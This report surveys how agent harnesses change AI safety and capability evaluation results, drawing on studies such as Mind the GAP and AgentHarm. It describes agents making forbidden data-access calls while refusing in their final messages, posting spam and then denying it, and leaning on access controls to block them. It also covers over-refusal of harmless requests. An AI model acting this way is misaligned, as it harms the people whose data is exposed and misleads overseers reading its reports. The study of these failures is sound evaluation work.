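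Judging by their logs, the format may also have contributed. When o1-mini had to register an account with false details, it refused three times in a row, started filling in the name field, and then refused twice more. The harness evidently didn't end the run after a refusal. If steps were independent, a model with a 12% chance of complying at each step would comply at least once in ten steps 72% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and the researchers describe only a few such logs, so this doesn't show that repetition caused GPT-4o's increase. Evaluators could test this by ending each run at the first refusal.

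The two versions of a request also differed, because the browser version often added details, such as an address to send a message to, so that the agent could finish without help. The judge, another copy of GPT-4o, made some errors in both directions, but they are unlikely to account for a 62-point difference.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents with simulated tools. It also compares how often models refuse requests in chat and as agents. The available figures are for adversarial prompts, which are designed to weaken refusals. GPT-4o refused 31.8% of these requests in chat and 9.1% as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent. Each percentage may come from as few as 44 requests, but the drop is large for both models.

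Without adversarial prompts, the agents' refusal rates depended heavily on the model and the instructions:

| Model | Standard instructions | Told to reason step by step | Told to use ReAct | Told to refuse harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 87.1% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 47.7% | 61.7% | 82.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 3.8% | 10.6% | 32.7% |

ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, raised refusals by 8 to 13 points, while general step-by-step reasoning barely changed them. This fits the idea that agents refuse more when the format lets them consider the request before each action. The standard instructions encouraged tool calls and discouraged handing the task back to the user, which may have lowered refusals in every column.

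### When a weak agent looks safe

An agent that doesn't complete a harmful task may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. Suppose one agent refuses 60% of harmful tasks and completes the rest, while another refuses none but can complete only 40%. Both have a harmful completion rate of 40%. With a better harness, the second agent's rate could rise towards 100%, while the first agent would still refuse most tasks.

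*AgentHarm* separates refusal from inability by pairing each malicious task with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, reporting a lost passport to a consulate takes much the same skills as ordering a fake one. GPT-4o scored about 90% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% on the harmless tasks they didn't refuse. Claude therefore scored only 13.5% on the malicious tasks mainly because it refused them. GPT-3.5 Turbo often lost points by inventing details or calling tools in the wrong order.

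GPT-4o sometimes neither refused nor complied. For example, when asked for a post encouraging self-harm, it might write one discouraging it. A scorer that checks only for refusals could count this as compliance.

BrowserART counts attempts whether or not they succeed, so an agent's lack of skill affects its score less. Kumar and colleagues also gave each agent ten harmless tasks, and left out a second harness, SeeAct, because its agents couldn't complete all of them. Without this check, a harness that barely works could make every model look safe. Refusal rates also help distinguish caution from inability. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, Qwen-2-VL-72B refused at most 5% of the harmful tasks in any category, so if it completed few of them, caution wasn't the reason.

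### Mind the GAP

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what a model said with what it did in the same run. Six models acted as assistants in settings such as a school, a law firm and a drug trial, with simulated tools and invented personal data. Users asked for data the assistant shouldn't access, usually while trying to manipulate it. The study has 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 that used legitimate requests as a check.

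The researchers also varied the system prompt. A safety version told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal, while another version urged it to call tools proactively. The table shows how often the models made no forbidden tool call, with about 750 runs behind each figure:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
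| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The prompts differed by only a few sentences, so the gaps in results are strong evidence that instructions in the harness change what the models do. GPT-5.2's results varied by 57 points across the prompts. DeepSeek became safer when the prompt encouraged tool use, apparently because it used tools less. The share of its runs with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

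The "GAP" of the title is a run in which the model makes a forbidden tool call but refuses in its final message. This happened in 219 of the runs with the safety prompt, or about 5%. With the prompt encouraging tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final messages but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. An evaluator who read only the final messages would have counted nearly five times as many successful refusals as there were. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent running GPT-5.1 posted a spam review and then said it couldn't help with spam.

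Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Some cases may have a simpler explanation. The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model may have fetched the records, identified what they were, and then declined to pass them on. Fetching them could still be a serious breach, but it differs from refusing a request while continuing to carry it out.

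Some models may also have relied on the harness to stop them. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt at manipulation but still requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The harness blocked those requests, but in other runs nothing would have blocked them.

The study had no chat-only condition, so it can't show how often these models would have refused the same requests in chat. Its subtitle, "Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents", is therefore a broader claim than the experiment supports. The results do show that a refusal in an agent's final message is poor evidence that the agent did nothing harmful.

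Cartagena and Teixeira also argue that Claude's lead mostly reflects avoiding tools rather than better judgement. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. But a model that refuses properly usually makes no tool call, so this comparison excludes most of the good refusals. With the prompt encouraging tool use, the paper's figures imply that most of Claude's runs without tool calls were explicit refusals. Checking whether Claude used its tools normally for the legitimate requests would be a better test.

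A similar problem affects the finding that blocking forbidden calls didn't deter models from attempting them. The block was revealed only after a model's first forbidden call, when the run already counted as unsafe, so blocking could hardly have changed that measure. It did reduce how often personal data appeared in the models' answers, by 6 to 31 points with the neutral prompt.

### Safety Under Scaffolding

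In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) examined whether a harness changes scores on ordinary safety benchmarks. The study collected 60,112 scored answers from six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. A ReAct harness lowered this by less than one percentage point, as did a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised the answer. A "map-reduce" harness lowered it by 7.3 points. This harness splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and then combines the answers.

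Much of that drop seems to be a measurement artefact. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, and the copies of the model working on the parts rarely saw the answer options. On a sample of 200 bias and truthfulness questions, showing the copies the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The rest of the drop could come from worse behaviour, worse reasoning or other changes to the prompts.

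Gringras then put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for 4,400 answers in total. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models may really be less sycophantic when the flattering answer isn't listed as an option. But part of each gap could come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The format also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions (57%, against 42% for Opus 4.6), while Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2).

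Averages across models can also hide large effects. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each combination of model and harness that people will use.

The refusal test was open-ended, so missing answer options can't explain its results. It had 375 harmless requests, many of which sound alarming, and 125 harmful ones. Map-reduce raised the overall score by 8.4 points because models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, went from refusing 57% of them to 37%. But models also refused fewer harmful requests. Llama 4's refusal rate on these fell from 94% to 83%, and the published averages imply a drop from roughly 91% to 83% across all six models. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have missed this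 drop. It is consistent with the idea that models refuse less when a harness breaks a request into parts, although the copy of the model that wrote the final answer still saw the whole request.

Results also depend on how evaluators detect refusals. An earlier version of the study searched answers for typical refusal phrases, a method that can misclassify the long reasoning that agents produce. When Gringras used a language model as the judge instead, an apparent 14-point decline for DeepSeek became a 4-point rise.

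The tiny average effect of ReAct doesn't contradict BrowserART, because the models in Gringras's ReAct harness could give harmful answers but couldn't carry out harmful actions. Their only tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, which they used in about a quarter of the logged runs.

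## How to separate the model's contribution from the harness's

The same harness can help one model and hurt another, as Gringras's map-reduce harness did on the sycophancy test, so no single number describes its effect. Evaluators can measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the harnesses and particular combinations of the two, most directly with a crossed design.

### The crossed design

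The usual analysis of a crossed design splits each score into five parts:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The average covers every model and harness in the experiment. A model effect is how far the model's mean score across harnesses is above or below that average, and a harness effect is the same difference for a harness's mean across models. The interaction is what remains of a pair's mean score after subtracting the average, the model effect and the harness effect. It is positive when a model and a harness work unusually well together. Noise is the difference between the score of one run and the mean score of repeated runs of the same pair.

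Suppose two models get these scores, and reruns always give the same result, so there is no noise:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Mean | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |

The model effects are −2.5 for A and +2.5 for B. The harness effects are −12.5 for harness 1 and +12.5 for harness 2. Without an interaction, A would score 62.5 − 2.5 − 12.5 = 47.5 in harness 1. It scores 40, so the interaction is −7.5. The interaction is +7.5 for A in harness 2 and for B in harness 1, and −7.5 for B in harness 2.

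To compare the sources of variation, we square each effect and add up the squares over the four scores:

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 × 2.5² | 25 | 3% |
| Harness | 4 × 12.5² | 625 | 71% |
| Interaction | 4 × 7.5² | 225 | 26% |

The choice of model can matter even though the model's share is only 3%. B leads by 20 points in harness 1 and A leads by 10 in harness 2, so the gaps largely cancel out in the averages. Someone who has to use harness 2 should choose A, even though B has the higher mean. Squaring also makes the harness's share 25 times the model's, although the harness means are only five times as far apart as the model means.

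Real scores contain noise, and with only one run per pair, evaluators can't distinguish it from an interaction. Suppose each score above came from one independent attempt at each of 100 tasks. A gains 40 points from switching to harness 2, and B gains 10. The 30-point difference would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 9 points, so there is probably some interaction. But A's 10-point lead in harness 2 would have a standard error of about 6, so the reversal in ranking could be due to chance.

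### The shares depend on what was compared

Adding a weak model C, which scores 10 and 20 in the two harnesses, raises the model's share from 3% to 77%. The harness's share falls to 15%, although A, B and the harnesses have not changed. Without C, replacing harness 1, the poor one, with a harness in which A scores 78 and B scores 69 also raises the model's share, to 97%.

The same thing happens with real data. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. Only one of the 60 pairs is missing. The first row below and the model and harness shares in the second are the paper's own figures, and the rest follow from its published scores:

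| Models and harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, five harnesses | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Top five models, five harnesses | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Top three models, five harnesses | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| Top three models, without Claude Code | 37% | 36% | 27% |

The top three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, average within 1.1 points of one another, so differences between the models explain little of the variation in their scores. Much of the remaining variation comes from Claude Code, where Astra and Sol fall to 55.4% and 53.2% while Fable scores 63.0%. The Binding Constraint Thesis covers only models of similar strength on long tasks, so it is consistent for the harness to explain a large share of the variation among the top three but a tiny share among all 11.

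*MedicalHarness* (Wang et al.) ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, which made it possible to separate noise from the interaction between model and harness. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and noise for 18%. These shares varied by type of task. The harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% when the agent had to find facts in long patient histories, and noise alone accounted for 40% on workflows where agents rarely succeeded.

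A claim that the harness explains some percentage of performance should come with a list of the models, harnesses and tasks it is based on. Evaluators usually pick a few well-known harnesses instead of drawing them at random, so the percentage isn't an estimate for harnesses in general.

Statistical models can also account for differences between tasks. CAISI's AI 800-3 report uses generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression, to estimate task difficulty and break down the variation in scores. It tested the method on 22 AI models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. People evaluating agents could add terms for the harness and its interaction with the AI model.

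### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Fully crossed designs are expensive, so larger studies often leave some combinations untested. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their shared software runs agents on hundreds of machines at once and records costs and transcripts. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness.

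Most of the benchmarks had one harness built for the task, but three had valid results from two harnesses. On two of those three, the researchers compared the specialised harness with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness had higher accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Some gaps on the coding tasks were very large. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, cite leaderboard scores for GPT-5 of 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness.

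The general-purpose harness cost less to run in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so its agents may have done less work. These results show that agents can score far below their ability in a shared harness, but not that the harness's generality caused the low scores.

On the third benchmark, a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. This is the same kind of interaction as in the worked example. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct, with a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Because both the model and the harness differ, this comparison can't show how much of the extra cost came from the harness.

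In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its own developer's harness, with three trials per task. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. However, the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and such a wide spread in capability raises that ratio. Claude Code also ran only Claude models, so we can't tell from these data whether it is a good harness in general or just a good match for Claude.

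### Removing one component at a time

A crossed design can show that a harness matters without showing which part of it matters. Researchers usually follow it with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component and keep everything else the same. SWE-agent does this with its editor.

Wang and colleagues built a simple harness with three components that they could switch off. These are the results for two models on 24 tasks in simulated hospital and insurance websites, averaged over three runs:

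| Component removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% success | 18% success |
| Summaries of old history | −39 points | −17 points |
| A plan shown on every turn | 0 points | −18 points |
| Direct access to tools | 0 points | −15 points |

The plan helped GPT-OSS keep going. Without it, its median number of turns fell from 176.5 to 63. Qwen performed just as well on these tasks without a plan. With so few tasks, the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, especially for GPT-OSS.

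The large effect of summaries also depends on the input limit, which the researchers set at 65,536 tokens so that long histories would overflow. With their full context, the five ordinary harnesses summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs. The 39 points therefore measure how much summaries contribute when the agent needs them, which is much more than they contribute to an ordinary score.

Removing one component at a time can also hide the importance of components that substitute for each other. When Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's results barely changed, perhaps because it could edit files with whichever remained. Researchers would have to remove both to measure how much the model depends on having at least one.

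Adding a harness doesn't always improve a model's results. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three models answering directly with the same models in three harnesses, mostly on mathematics and science questions. On one set of 198 science questions, Qwen3.5-27B solved 8 to 13 questions with a harness that it had missed on its own, depending on the harness, but missed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly on its own. The model attempted each question only once per setup, so rerunning the same setup would probably have produced some of these changes too.

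They also varied the harness's components. Loading written guidance on how to solve problems raised accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons. On 30 competition mathematics problems with four attempts each, removing the tools from one harness raised Kimi K2.6's correct attempts from 104 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. Removing the tools also removed the instructions about them, so the shorter prompt could explain the improvement.

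### Unseen tasks, larger budgets and transcripts

To check whether a harness helps beyond the tasks its developers worked with, evaluators can freeze it and compare it with a simple harness on both those tasks and new ones. If it scores 20 points higher than the simple harness on the old tasks but only 5 points higher on the new ones, most of its benefit probably doesn't carry over. Comparing these gains is better than comparing the harness's own scores, which could drop just because the new tasks are harder.

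ARC Prize does something similar when it verifies outside submissions. It runs them on the Semi-Private games and, for ARC-AGI-3, accepts a result if the public and Semi-Private scores are within 15 points of each other. This can catch a harness that just replays solutions to the public games, but a harness could be tuned a fair amount to those games and still pass.

Evaluators can test whether a budget is limiting a model's score by raising the budget in steps until the score stops improving. A score that levels off suggests that more of the same resource won't help in that harness, though a different harness might still use the extra budget better. AISI's cyber scores hadn't levelled off even at 50 million tokens.

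The reasoning budget can also change a ranking. In *ShellBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 48.9% at its highest. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 went from 37.8% to 42.7%, so it was ahead of Claude at low effort but behind at high. More effort doesn't always help. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1 points, and Kapoor and colleagues found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons.

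Transcripts can show why a run failed. Wang and colleagues checked how often agents gave any answer on two types of task. In nine of ten comparisons, the harnesses differed more in this answer rate than in scores on the questions answered in every harness. For example, Qwen in a harness called ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, so a low score there is weak evidence that Qwen can't do the calculations.

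The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's transcripts revealed a more serious fault in one customer-service harness, whose prompt included real test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. On another benchmark, the task instructions required a blank answer if agents couldn't find the information, but the harness instructions required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the scorer marked the explanation wrong.

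Some failures have nothing to do with the agent. *Harbor-Index* reviewed four tasks on which every run timed out because the software never triggered the events that the scorer was waiting for. In the *ShellBench* restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they didn't name all the required source files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. The harness seems to have affected how Sol reported its work much more than which restaurant it chose.

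Evaluators can also try the interface themselves, as the *VideoGameBench* researchers did, though an interface that defeats people may still suit a model.

### Which harness should a score use?

Even a perfect crossed design gives evaluators several scores per model, but most leaderboards print only one. People who disagree about which score to print often want to answer different questions.

Zhu and colleagues propose testing all models with a common minimal harness, which they compare to testing different wings in the same wind tunnel. They would also fix the environment, number each version of the set-up, and compare scores only within a version. Product developers could still use any harness they like. This approach suits research questions, such as whether a new training method made a model better at using tools. But the ranking can depend on which harness is chosen. In the worked example,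 B would come first with harness 1 and A would come first with harness 2, even though either test would be consistent.

In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's answer was to use each provider's recommended settings, which match the model's training and the features that customers get. The resulting scores help a software company choose which model to build on. The main objection is that providers recommend different settings, so a gap between two models' scores may come from differences in their memory features. Using these settings also gives providers some control over how others test their products.

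For decisions about a model's safeguards, evaluators usually want the strongest harness available, because a real attacker could build one too. In its checklist for this, the UK's AI Security Institute tells researchers to fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might raise its score. But this search has no natural end. If a team spends a month on model A and a day on model B, A's higher score may reflect the extra work. A strong harness may also do much of the task itself, as Incalmo did.

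Koc and colleagues evaluate agents from the perspective of people who use finished products. Someone choosing an assistant picks a model and a harness together, so *ShellBench* tests each harness as its developer ships it. They did not test DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one harness because that would have required modifying the harness. These scores are useful for deciding what to buy or deploy, especially alongside costs. The harnesses Pi and OpenClaw had almost identical average pass rates, but a run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. But products change often, so a score may soon be out of date. It also can't show which part of the product is responsible for the result.

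### Official rules and guidance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leans towards testing models with the strongest harness. According to the European Commission, its safety rules apply to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

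Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* recognise that a model's risks depend partly on the software around it and the computing power available when it runs. They should cover both in their assessments, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The chapter's appendix on evaluations requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The Future of Life Institute's summary says evaluators can adapt harnesses, tools, prompts, extra training and computing time, among other things. It found that developers were already reporting some of these adaptations in November 2025, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests.

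During development, companies can run lighter evaluations that don't have to follow the appendix, but they must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. A low score from an early, lightly tuned test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low score from the full assessment.

In the United States, the guidance is voluntary. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) formally excludes agent evaluations from the scope of its guidance, but says that many of the practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to AI 800-2 and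 METR's example protocol for questions of harness design.

Laboratories also publish safety frameworks explaining how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Under the EU code, a signatory's framework must define levels of risk, justify when the company will run extra tests, and describe the safeguards for each level. Every update needs a version number and a list of changes. But the code requires only a "high-level description" of the testing process, so a framework can comply without giving the harness or token budget behind any particular score. Readers have to look for those in the report on each model, and some reports, such as Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, omit them.
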